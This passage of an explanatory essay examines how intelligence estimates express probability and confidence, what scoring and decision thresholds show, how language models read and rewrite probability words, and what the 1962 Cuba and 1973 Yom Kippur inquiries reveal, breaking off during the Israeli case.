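# What failures of intelligence estimates teach about using AI forecasts in crisis decisions

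## What an intelligence estimate is and how it meets a decision

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment by analysts about something unknown or still to come, prepared for the people who must decide what to do about it. Typical subjects are whether a rival state is building a nuclear weapon and whether the troops on a border will cross it. Leaders in a crisis usually have to choose before anyone can prove the answer, so analysts judge what is probable. The United States has written formal estimates since 1950. Hundreds are now public, along with inquiries into the ones that failed and records of what presidents did with them.

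AI systems now forecast the same kinds of events as intelligence analysts do, and the CIA has begun to use them in writing reports. An official who gives a president an AI forecast faces many of the problems that analysts have faced for 75 years, so the analysts' record is a sensible place to start.

### From raw reports to a leader's desk

In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. For senses, the service has officers who recruit sources, satellites that photograph missile sites, and intercepted messages. Analysts do the sense-making, and most of what they write is short and concerns the latest development. In *The Limits of Prediction*, CIA analyst Bobby W. (2019) considers forecasts in this kind of work the most accurate, because most of them extend a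 trend only a short way ahead.

The most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint estimate of the US intelligence agencies on one question. It dates from reforms made in 1950, after the CIA failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of South Korea. Today the National Intelligence Council (NIC) drafts and coordinates joint estimates. The NIC is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

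A senior civilian or military official or the chair of a congressional committee can request an NIE, and the NIC can also start one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. One of the NIC's senior experts then writes the terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafters and the schedule. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains that the agencies comment on these terms before drafting begins, and that analysts from several agencies write the first draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then go through the draft together, which can take a long time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. The agency heads consider the result, and an agency that still disagrees can record a dissent.

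Roundtables to settle the scope of an estimate on terrorist threats to the US homeland began in October 2006, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. A draft went to officers across the agencies in May 2007, before several days of coordination meetings. The people who had collected the intelligence also checked whether the text used their sources properly.

In a crisis, an estimate may have to be finished in hours instead of seven months. On 5 November 1956, while British, French and Israeli forces were attacking Egypt, the Soviet premier sent London and Paris a threatening note. The CIA's estimators received the official translation at about nine in the evening. One of them drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in roughly half an hour, and the intelligence chiefs discussed it until almost midnight before clearing it. Working that fast leaves little time to find out who disagrees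 and why.

Even a careful estimate is only one of many influences on a leader. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimating office from 1952 to 1967, counts intelligence as one of "a score of forces at work" on policy in his collected essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). The joint process has also weakened lately. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring National Intelligence Council assessments in 2025, which reduced the number of joint reports on subjects including Iran, and that it has since resumed work on some. In late November 2026, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) described the CIA as still reluctant to lend staff to the council.

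### Facts, judgments and forecasts

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for all US intelligence analysis, require analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. Suppose satellite images show forty more tanks near a border than last week. That is about as close to a fact as intelligence gets, since the tanks could be decoys. "The army is preparing to attack" is a judgment about the present. It is already true or false, someone in the other country's government knows which, and a stolen document might show it. "The army will attack this month" is a forecast, and possibly nobody knows yet whether it is true, not even the general who would give the order. A senior analyst once told Bobby W. that even a seat in a foreign country's cabinet meeting would not let him say what that country would do.

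Both the judgment and the forecast are estimates. "Estimating," Kent wrote, "is what you do when you do not know."

Each also needs two separate descriptions of its uncertainty. Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks the event or claim is. Analytic confidence is how well founded the analyst thinks that judgment is, given the sources and the reasoning. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, use a coin to show the difference. An analyst can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, because further information will hardly change the figure. She might also put the chance that a general will join a coup at 50%, based on one untested source. Her confidence in that estimate would be low, because a new intercept could move it to 10% or 90%.

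Real estimates have often conflated likelihood with confidence. The 2007 NIE on Iran's nuclear programme explained the distinction in its opening pages. Its key judgments then used the word "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable a statement was, by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgment. The NIE assessed with "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007. A reader could not tell whether that meant a 20% or a 60% chance that Iran had restarted it.

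ODNI's rules now forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but confusion about them has persisted. A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and made public in 2024, found that agencies still used different criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence, and that "moderate" seemed to be the default for most products. It calls likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable". An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and hold that view with moderate confidence, but it is nonsense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence. That seems right, and it is compatible with the coin example. Confidence can be high or low when the likelihood is near the middle of the scale, but a likelihood near 0 or 100% needs a firm basis to be worth stating.

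### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If one border standoff in ten leads to shooting, the base rate, or general frequency, of shooting is 10%. An analyst who gives every standoff a 10% chance will be perfectly calibrated but will not help anyone identify the more dangerous ones.

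The Brier score measures accuracy forecast by forecast. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

(p − o)²

averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A 90% forecast of something that does not happen scores 0.81. A 60% forecast of the same thing scores 0.36. Constant forecasts of 50% score 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone who averages worse than 0.25 would have done better to say 50% every time. The analyst who gives each standoff 10% averages 0.09, which looks excellent and reflects only how rare shooting is. For this reason a fair comparison of Brier scores needs forecasters who answered the same questions.

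The Brier score squares the error so that analysts expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Friedman and Zeckhauser object to the common idea of judging analysts by a "batting average" instead. They imagine an analyst in spring 2012 who thinks Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, has a 60% chance of lasting the year. If she names one outcome and gets a point for being right, she expects 0.6 points. If she states her honest 60–40 split and gets whatever share she gave to the true outcome, she expects only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, so she does better by claiming false certainty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, her honest 60% has an expected score of 0.24, and a claim of 100% has an expected score of 0.40. In general, someone who believes p and states q expects to score (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p.

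Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites research in which Canadian analysts resisted giving numbers, partly because others could use them to grade the analysts' work.

One bad outcome does not prove a forecast wrong, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Bobby W. wants analysts to tell policymakers in advance that some developments they have called unlikely will occur, even if this looks like negligence when it happens. A surprise is still some evidence about a forecast's quality. Suppose one forecaster gave an attack a 90% chance, another gave it 60%, and no attack came. The second had given that outcome a 40% chance and the first only 10%, so the result favours the second by four to one. A single case can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Because grave crises are rare, a track record has to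 come mostly from smaller questions, and skill on those may not carry over to crises.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

An accurate probability does not by itself tell a leader what to do. Suppose that acting on a false threat costs C, that failing to act on a real one costs L, and that the threat is real with probability p. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Acting is better when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

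p > C/(C + L)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is 10% if C = 1 and L = 9. On the official US scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 20% to 45%, so a threat that analysts rightly call unlikely can still justify action. At 30%, for example, the expected loss is 2.7 from waiting and 0.7 from acting.

In September 1962, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, US intelligence analysts argued in a formal estimate that the Soviet Union would not place offensive missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, pressed for reconnaissance flights anyway, and the flights found the missiles. McCone disagreed with his analysts, but someone who accepted their estimate could also have pressed for the flights, because missing the missiles would have been far worse than making an unnecessary flight.

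Estimates have often been little help with this kind of reasoning. Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that 53% discussed a single possibility without explaining the alternatives. They argue that a possibility's significance is its probability multiplied by its consequences, so an analyst who ranks possibilities by probability alone will leave out some that a leader needs to see.

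Analytic confidence does not appear in the formula, but it helps a leader decide whether to wait and gather more evidence. With C still 1, L still 9 and an estimate of 20%, acting at once has an expected cost of 0.8. If the estimate rests on one source, and a day of checking is equally likely to move it to 0 or 40%, the leader can wait and act only if it rises to 40%. This lowers the expected cost to 0.3, provided the attack does not come during that day. If another day cannot improve the evidence, waiting gains nothing.

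The formula also assumes that acting in time prevents the loss and that the action does not change p. The second assumption may fail in a crisis, because an alert meant to deter an attack may provoke one. The leader then needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if someone takes a given action or a given event occurs. According to Bobby W., requests for these forecasts tend to make analysts uncomfortable because they feel there is a firewall between themselves and policy. Analysts do answer such requests, as when the NIC judged before the 2026 US attack on Iran that even a large-scale assault would be unlikely to oust the regime. Griffin notes in *Estimating the estimators* that the administration declined to say whether President Trump had received that assessment before ordering the operation.

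### Politicization

Politicization occurs when the policy that an estimate's authors or readers want shapes the estimate or how people interpret it. ODNI's standards bar analysts from letting a "preference for a particular policy" influence their judgments. Gregory Treverton, a former NIC chairman whom Griffin quotes, says analysts worry about writing to suit a policymaker's preference and, worse, about being pressured to do so.

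The definition of politicization used here is wider, since it includes the interests of the people who write the estimate. In the late 1950s, when the US Air Force wanted a large bomber fleet, its intelligence staff dissented from the view that the Soviet Union would enlarge its heavy bomber force only modestly. The definition also includes what officials do with intelligence after analysts finish it. In July 2026, as Griffin recounts, the Trump administration drew on the NIC's authority to argue that China had interfered in the 2020 election, but the Associated Press concluded that the declassified documents showed the opposite. An estimate that is wrong or pleases a president is not necessarily politicized. That depends on what shaped it, which outsiders can seldom observe directly.

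### Two forms of AI input

An AI forecast is a probability that an AI system gives for a future or unknown event. An AI-assisted report is an intelligence report in which an AI system did part of the analysis or writing. The forecast is easier to check than the report, because researchers can put many questions to a system, wait for the outcomes and compute a Brier score. But a probability alone leaves out analytic confidence, and a leader needs to know the basis for a 20% estimate as much when it comes from an AI system as when it comes from an analyst.

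AI-written reports are harder to score, and they are already in use. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes the report as written with no human involvement. Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts". That separation may be hard to maintain, because choosing between "likely" and "very likely" in a key judgment is part of the thinking, and key judgments are the part of an estimate a busy reader is most likely to see. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the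 CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

### The kinds of evidence

In *Estimative Intelligence*, Ford sums up the American experience by saying that some estimates have been wrong, some too vague to use, and some accurate but ignored. Different evidence bears on each failure. Surveys can measure vagueness by asking readers what number they attach to a phrase, although answering a survey is very different from deciding on a war. Official inquiries can obtain secret drafts and question witnesses, but governments mostly order them after disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often estimates fail. Records of decisions show what leaders did with an estimate, but not what they would have done without it.

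Scored forecasts are the best evidence on accuracy because they count successes as well as failures. Tournaments now score AI forecasts in the same way, but only on questions that resolve clearly and fairly soon, which many crisis questions do not. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, such as a new analytic method or a piece of advice, but the stakes are far lower than in a real crisis. Public evidence is scarcest on AI inside working agencies, and consists largely of one reported incident from 2026 and interviews with the people who would use the forecasts. Interviews can show what those people would trust, which may differ from what would improve their decisions.

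## What readers take probability words to mean

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies finished NIE 29-51, an estimate of whether the Soviet Union or its satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the agencies meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls answering that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20%, another 80%, and the rest were in between.

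A leader with a decision threshold of 50% would have waited if the estimate meant 20% and acted if it meant 80%. The disagreement also makes the estimate impossible to score. No attack came, so its Brier score is 0.04 under the first reading and 0.64 under the second.

The agencies returned to the question about six weeks later. The CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) lists Soviet equipment arriving in Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania, and Bulgarian units moving towards the Yugoslav border. The agencies decided that these developments gave "added emphasis" to their earlier judgment, and repeated the phrase "serious possibility". A reader could tell that they were more worried, but not whether their estimate had risen from 20% to 30% or from 65% to 75%.

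### Kent's table and its critics

Kent and a colleague on the board, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but soon gave this up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. Their second attempt started with the odds and had only five levels.

| Phrase | Chance |
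|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent left "possible" out of the five steps. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. He also wanted them never to modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". He admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" also means a fairly low chance, somewhere under 40%.

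Many colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it. Kent called his more thoughtful opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets believed that a writer on world affairs can convey only a general sense of things. They liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating them, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a "bogus precision". Kent thought their view defeatist, but he conceded that there were probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that those readers would miss the precise meaning of a carefully chosen "probable". The mathematicians disagreed among themselves. Analysts of aerial photographs used "possible" roughly where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain".

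Wark measured the disagreement in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared alongside Kent's essay. He sent a questionnaire to intelligence offices and a simpler version to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and 240 analysts and 63 policy officers replied. The analysts gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one, and 16 of the 41 met that standard.

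Analysts and policy officers largely agreed on what "probably" meant. The most common answer was 75% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, and nearly nine in ten of each group were within 10 points of it. They agreed much less on "possibly". The most common answer was 50%, but only about half of each group came close to it. Agreement on "serious possibility" was no better, with answers spread mainly between 25% and 95%. Respondents also agreed on some meanings that differed from Kent's. His table put "probably not" at 30%, while respondents most often put it at 20%.

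Of the 303 people who replied, only one thought that no number suited any of the expressions. Wark suspected that people who disliked numerical definitions had not returned the form, so the survey probably overstates how acceptable numbers were. That bias does not weaken the evidence of disagreement, which came from people willing to answer. Wark would also have counted a consensus on a word even if up to three in ten respondents read it quite differently from the rest.

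### The official scales

Kent dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary, but the United States and the United Kingdom now have one. ODNI requires US analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms, each covering seven bands. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved the rules again in June 2023. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current British scale, called the probability yardstick.

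| US range | US terms | UK range (approximate) | UK terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance; remote | Above 0 to 5% | Remote chance |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 10–20% | Highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | Unlikely; improbable | 25–35% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 40% to under 50% | Realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | Likely; probable | 55–75% | Likely; probable |
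| 80–95% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–90% | Highly likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95% to under 100% | Almost certain |

The two scales are similar but not interchangeable. A 42% chance of an attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its bands, so it has no term for an exactly even chance. NATO has a third scale. In the version given in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "highly likely" means more than 90%, whereas the British "highly likely" stops at 90%. Allies who exchange assessments in a crisis would need to say which scale they are using.

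"Realistic possibility" is also the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban. The case for it is that it has a stated range and that British assessments can print the yardstick for the reader. Defence Intelligence, the British military's intelligence organisation, uses the phrase in updates on the war in Ukraine, so it has had to explain it to the public.

The American definition of "unlikely" runs up to 45%, while the consensus in Wark's survey was 10% to 30%. If analysts call a 40% chance of war "unlikely", some readers will think the risk is much lower, unless readers' habits have changed a great deal since the survey.

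### Whether readers follow a scale

Even when a government defines its probability words, readers have to remember the definitions while reading about something else. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of presenting scales that define these words, including printing the numerical range in brackets after each phrase. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analyses their data and also describes an experiment in which 1,202 online participants read a made-up intelligence assessment. The assessment expressed probabilities in words, numerical ranges, or both. Participants' interpretations agreed significantly better with NATO's scale when the assessment included ranges than when it used only words.

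The participants were members of the public, and none of them had to make a decision. The result is also slightly circular, since people who have just seen "60–90%" can repeat it. But that is also the reason to print the range, because readers then don't need to know the scale.

Readers outside intelligence also disagree about what probability words mean. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools 24 studies covering 145 terms. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10% and "very likely" to mean 84%, but interpretations varied widely both between and within studies.

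Another approach is to base the scale on how readers understand each phrase. Wintle and colleagues describe a method in which researchers ask people to rate how well a given number, such as 27%, could stand in for a given phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The ratings for all the numbers form a curve for each phrase, and the phrase's band is set where the curve is highest. Other researchers have done this for the terms in the American and British scales. This method should reduce the average error, but people whose own curves peak elsewhere will still misread the phrase.

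People also read the same probability phrase as a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are severe, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer et al., 2025). The effect of severity matters in a crisis because leaders already need less certainty to act when missing an attack would do more harm. A leader who also reads "unlikely" as a higher chance because the threat is nuclear counts the same danger twice.

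### What rounding a number to a word costs

Probability words lose information even for a reader who has memorized the scale, because American analysts call both 25% and 40% "unlikely." If failing to act on a real threat is twice as harmful as acting on a false one, a leader should act only when the probability of the threat is above one third, which means waiting at 25% and acting at 40%.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts generally lose when words replace numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers answering 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers changed each forecast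 to the midpoint of its verbal band and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. For example, they changed a 60% forecast to 67.5%, the midpoint of "likely" on the US scale.

They did this for the current US bands, for seven equal bands, and for two vaguer ways of writing. Three bands represent analysts who use "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" to convey likelihood. Two bands represent phrases like "we assess", from which the reader learns little more than that the analyst thinks a claim is probably true. The table shows the average percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score. Superforecasters are the people who placed in the top 2% in any year.

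| Forecasters | Current US bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The last row looks more dramatic than it is because superforecasters often had scores near zero, where a tiny change is a large percentage. A forecast of 2% for something that does not happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 7% raises the score to 0.0049. The new score is about twelve times as bad, but few leaders would notice the difference. Superforecasters' median loss on the current US bands was only 1.7%.

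For most forecasters, then, ODNI's seven bands reduce accuracy very little, and the serious losses come from "we assess" and from confidence levels used as probabilities. However, the calculation assumes that every reader takes "likely" to mean exactly 67.5%. Wark's respondents did not, so the real loss includes misreading as well as rounding, and misreading may well be the larger part.

Friedman and colleagues also asked who could make fine distinctions between probabilities. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven levels. An hour's training in probability helped ordinary forecasters, as did working in a group. Education and skill with numbers predicted almost none of this ability after controlling for overall accuracy, so people without a quantitative background can apparently learn it. But the forecasters were volunteers and made their forecasts an average of 76 days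 before a question closed, so the study cannot show how precise an analyst can be about a war five years away.

### Objections to giving numbers

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The NIC explained in 2007 that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The tournament is relevant to this objection because its organisers did not try to choose questions that suited statistical models. Participants could use whatever methods they thought best, and their finer distinctions generally carried information.

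The objection that numbers can be falsely precise still has some force. Rounding forecasts to seven equal bands worsened the scores of untrained people working alone by only half a percent, so much of their extra detail was worth little. Among forecasters in general, rounding probabilities below about 14% or above 86% slightly improved the median score. An ordinary analyst's 2% may therefore be falsely precise in a way that a 35% is not. A rounder number or a range, such as "about 30%" or "25–35%", shows that the estimate is imprecise without requiring the reader to know a scale.

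Kent knew that some readers dislike numbers. That seems a good reason to keep the probability word but not to omit the number, since people in the NATO experiment did better when they saw both. ODNI's directive requires a term from the scale but doesn't ban printing a number next to it.

The risk that readers will mistake a number for a measurement is harder to dismiss. The UK government says it uses words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% might suggest that they do. Kent's office faced the same problem when officials demanded tables showing how another country might divide its future nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts feared that someone would separate the tables from their warnings, so they overprinted the tables in red with an order not to use them without the cautionary text.

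Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser have examined this "illusion of rigour" in experiments with national security professionals. An AI forecast probably strengthens the illusion, because a figure from a computer looks calculated, and a system can print 31.7% as easily as 30%. Rounding the figure and stating the analytic confidence next to it would both help. Replacing 31.7% with "unlikely" would hide the false precision, but the reader would have to guess the number.

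### How language models read and write the words

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn probability words from human writing and have picked up many human habits. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number for each of eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to give somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Human answers to "possible" tend to cluster either near zero or near 50%, so rather few readers take it to mean about 37%. Among Wark's intelligence analysts in the 1960s, the most common answer was 50%, close to the models' average.

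The researchers also tested whether each model used probability phrases consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four smaller models were off by more than 26 points on average, worse than the 25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. An agency that runs a small model on its own secure computers should not assume that it handles these phrases as a leading model does.

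Context can also affect how a model interprets a probability word. Petridis and colleagues recount a 2024 finding that models assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when they judged the accompanying statement true, and that this bias was much larger in models than in people. If that still holds, a model summarising an analyst's "likely" could shift its meaning towards the model's own view of the question.

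Choosing a word for a known probability is a separate skill. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 sample probabilities for events such as floods. Each model had to pick one term for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the estimate was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured how well models used the terms in the right order. The next best model scored 0.78, and several did much worse. For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37. The models kept choosing cautious, middling terms such as "somewhat certain", and giving them the relevant statistics directly did not help.

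This criticism may be a little too harsh. Even the most spread-out samples had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat certain" was a defensible description of many of them. Spread is also different from analytic confidence. Still, an official should be wary of a confidence level that a model assigns without being given a rule for it.

In both tests the researchers told the model what to translate, but when a model hedges its own answer, the word may not match its chance of being right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models' hedges with human ratings of 115 expressions and found that models often used "possible" for answers with less doubt than a person would mean by the word. Their main tests used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are now old, and consisted largely of mathematics, science and medical questions.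 *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also cites several studies in which hedges did not match a model's internal confidence. Researchers are trying to correct this through training, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that ties each level of a model's confidence to a phrase that people read in roughly the same way.

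### From 30% to "possible" to a summary

An AI-assisted report may pass through several models before a person reads it. To test how rewriting changes hedges, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, and rewrite them for a newspaper or a patient. Depending on the model, the level of certainty changed in 30% to 49% of the rewritten sentences on average. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

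Radiology reports are probably the closer analogy to intelligence, since they contain carefully hedged observations about one case. The models distorted these less often than the scientific findings, but errors accumulated when Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The share of sentences more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Larger models were not reliably better. When explicitly told to preserve meaning and certainty, the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often, but they still changed it in roughly 40% of the scientific sentences.

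Suppose that one model puts the chance of an attack at 30% but writes only that an attack is "possible" in its draft. A second model that summarises the draft can't recover the 30% figure from that word. If an official asks it for a number, the results of Petridis and colleagues suggest it would answer around 50%. Suppose also that missing a real attack is 1.5 times as harmful as responding to a false one, so the leader should act only if the chance of an attack is above 40%. At 30% the leader should wait, since waiting has an expected harm of 0.45 and acting has one of 0.7, but a leader who is given the 50% figure will act.

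The second model might also drop the hedge from its summary and write that the enemy is preparing to attack. Or a reader trained in Kent's usage might conclude that nobody had been able to estimate the odds, even though a model had estimated them an hour earlier. None of these studies used intelligence reports or tested the whole chain, so they don't show how often such errors would occur in an agency.

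Following the official scale would not entirely solve the problem. On both the American and British scales, 30% is "unlikely", a word that Wark's respondents most often took to mean 20%. Kent warned in a footnote that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would sound more negative than the analyst intended, and he advised using a few more words. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made the opposite error in 1961, when they described their own estimate of a 30% chance of success at the Bay of Pigs as "a fair chance".

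The simplest protection is to keep the figure attached to the word, as in "unlikely (about 30%)", and to require every later version to copy both. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief got something close to this when he gave ChatGPT his own scale and asked it about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine. It answered "Possible (30–50%)", so a second model summarising that answer would at least have the range. Software can also check whether 30% in a forecast is still 30% in the summary. It is much harder to check whether a hedge in words has kept its strength. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two passages sounded more certain, the participants agreed only weakly.

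## Inquiries into estimates that turned out wrong

A clearly worded estimate can still be wrong. Official inquiries into estimates on Cuba, Israel and Iraq explain in unusual detail how capable people reached wrong answers. The forecasts made before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 have not had a public inquiry on that scale, but they are a useful comparison because US intelligence correctly predicted the invasion but misjudged how the war would go.

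### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On 19 September the US intelligence agencies finished Special NIE 85-3-62, an assessment of the build-up that appears in part in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They wrote that putting medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a "considerable military advantage", but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean accepting far more risk than before. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

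The estimate's conclusions gave no probability for the missiles. Kent, whose board was responsible for the estimate, later described the judgment as "unlikely" in one passage and "highly unlikely" in another. On today's official scales, those terms could mean anything from 10% to 45%.

The analysts had almost no direct evidence. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Kent recalled that human observers had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that might have referred to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong, so analysts had some reason to discount their reports.

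The analysts therefore relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and, the analysts assumed, knew how angry Americans were about Castro. The precedent was weaker than it looked, because the Soviet Union had secretly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959, as the historians Matthias Uhl and Vladimir Ivkin described in 2001. The analysts believed that Moscow was arming Cuba to deter an invasion, but Kent admitted that they did not go on to argue that long-range missiles might deter one even better.

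President Kennedy's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reported in February 1963 that the failure had three causes: poor intelligence coverage of Cuba, a rigid belief that Moscow would not take the risk, and an unimaginative reading of the available indicators. The board's report, reprinted in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, also describes two procedural failures. The drafters warned in the body of the estimate that the possibility of missiles needed careful examination, but left this warning out of the conclusions. CIA analysts also mistook an instruction to check certain reports with the photo interpreters for a ban on publishing anything the interpreters couldn't verify, so reports of offensive weapons did not appear even in the president's daily intelligence summary.

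Kent defended the estimate by arguing that no method can foresee when an opponent is about to make a "dramatically wrong decision". He said the analysts had correctly judged how the United States would react, and Khrushchev had misjudged it. He also rejected the alternative of listing the worst things an enemy could do, because leaders who constantly receive such lists will stop listening or get scared and choose a bad policy.

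This defence is only partly convincing. The analysts had to predict what Khrushchev would do, and they did so largely by working out what would be wise for him to do. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply to Kent in the CIA's journal, points out that they apparently never tested the assumption that Moscow understood American anger. He suggests that checking it might have led Washington to state its feelings plainly to the Soviets. Kennedy did warn publicly against offensive missiles in early September, but the Soviet operation was well under way by then, so a check in the spring might have helped more.

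### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. The day before, Israeli military intelligence was still calling war a "low probability" and even "lower than low". The Agranat Commission (1974), led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, found that the analysts had received many warnings in the preceding days. They could also see that the forces along both fronts were larger than ever before, but they decided that Egypt was holding an exercise and that Syria's deployment was defensive.

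The commission traced this error to an assumption known as "the conception", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. By 1973 the first part was out of date, because President Sadat had decided to fight a more limited war without waiting for the aircraft. The second part made the error worse, because once analysts had ruled out an Egyptian attack, they had a reason to dismiss the Syrian tanks as well.

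The director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves, and the army had based its defence plans on that promise. The commission found no grounds for the promise. When Zeira gave a warning, at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, he expected the war to start at six in the evening, four hours later than it did.

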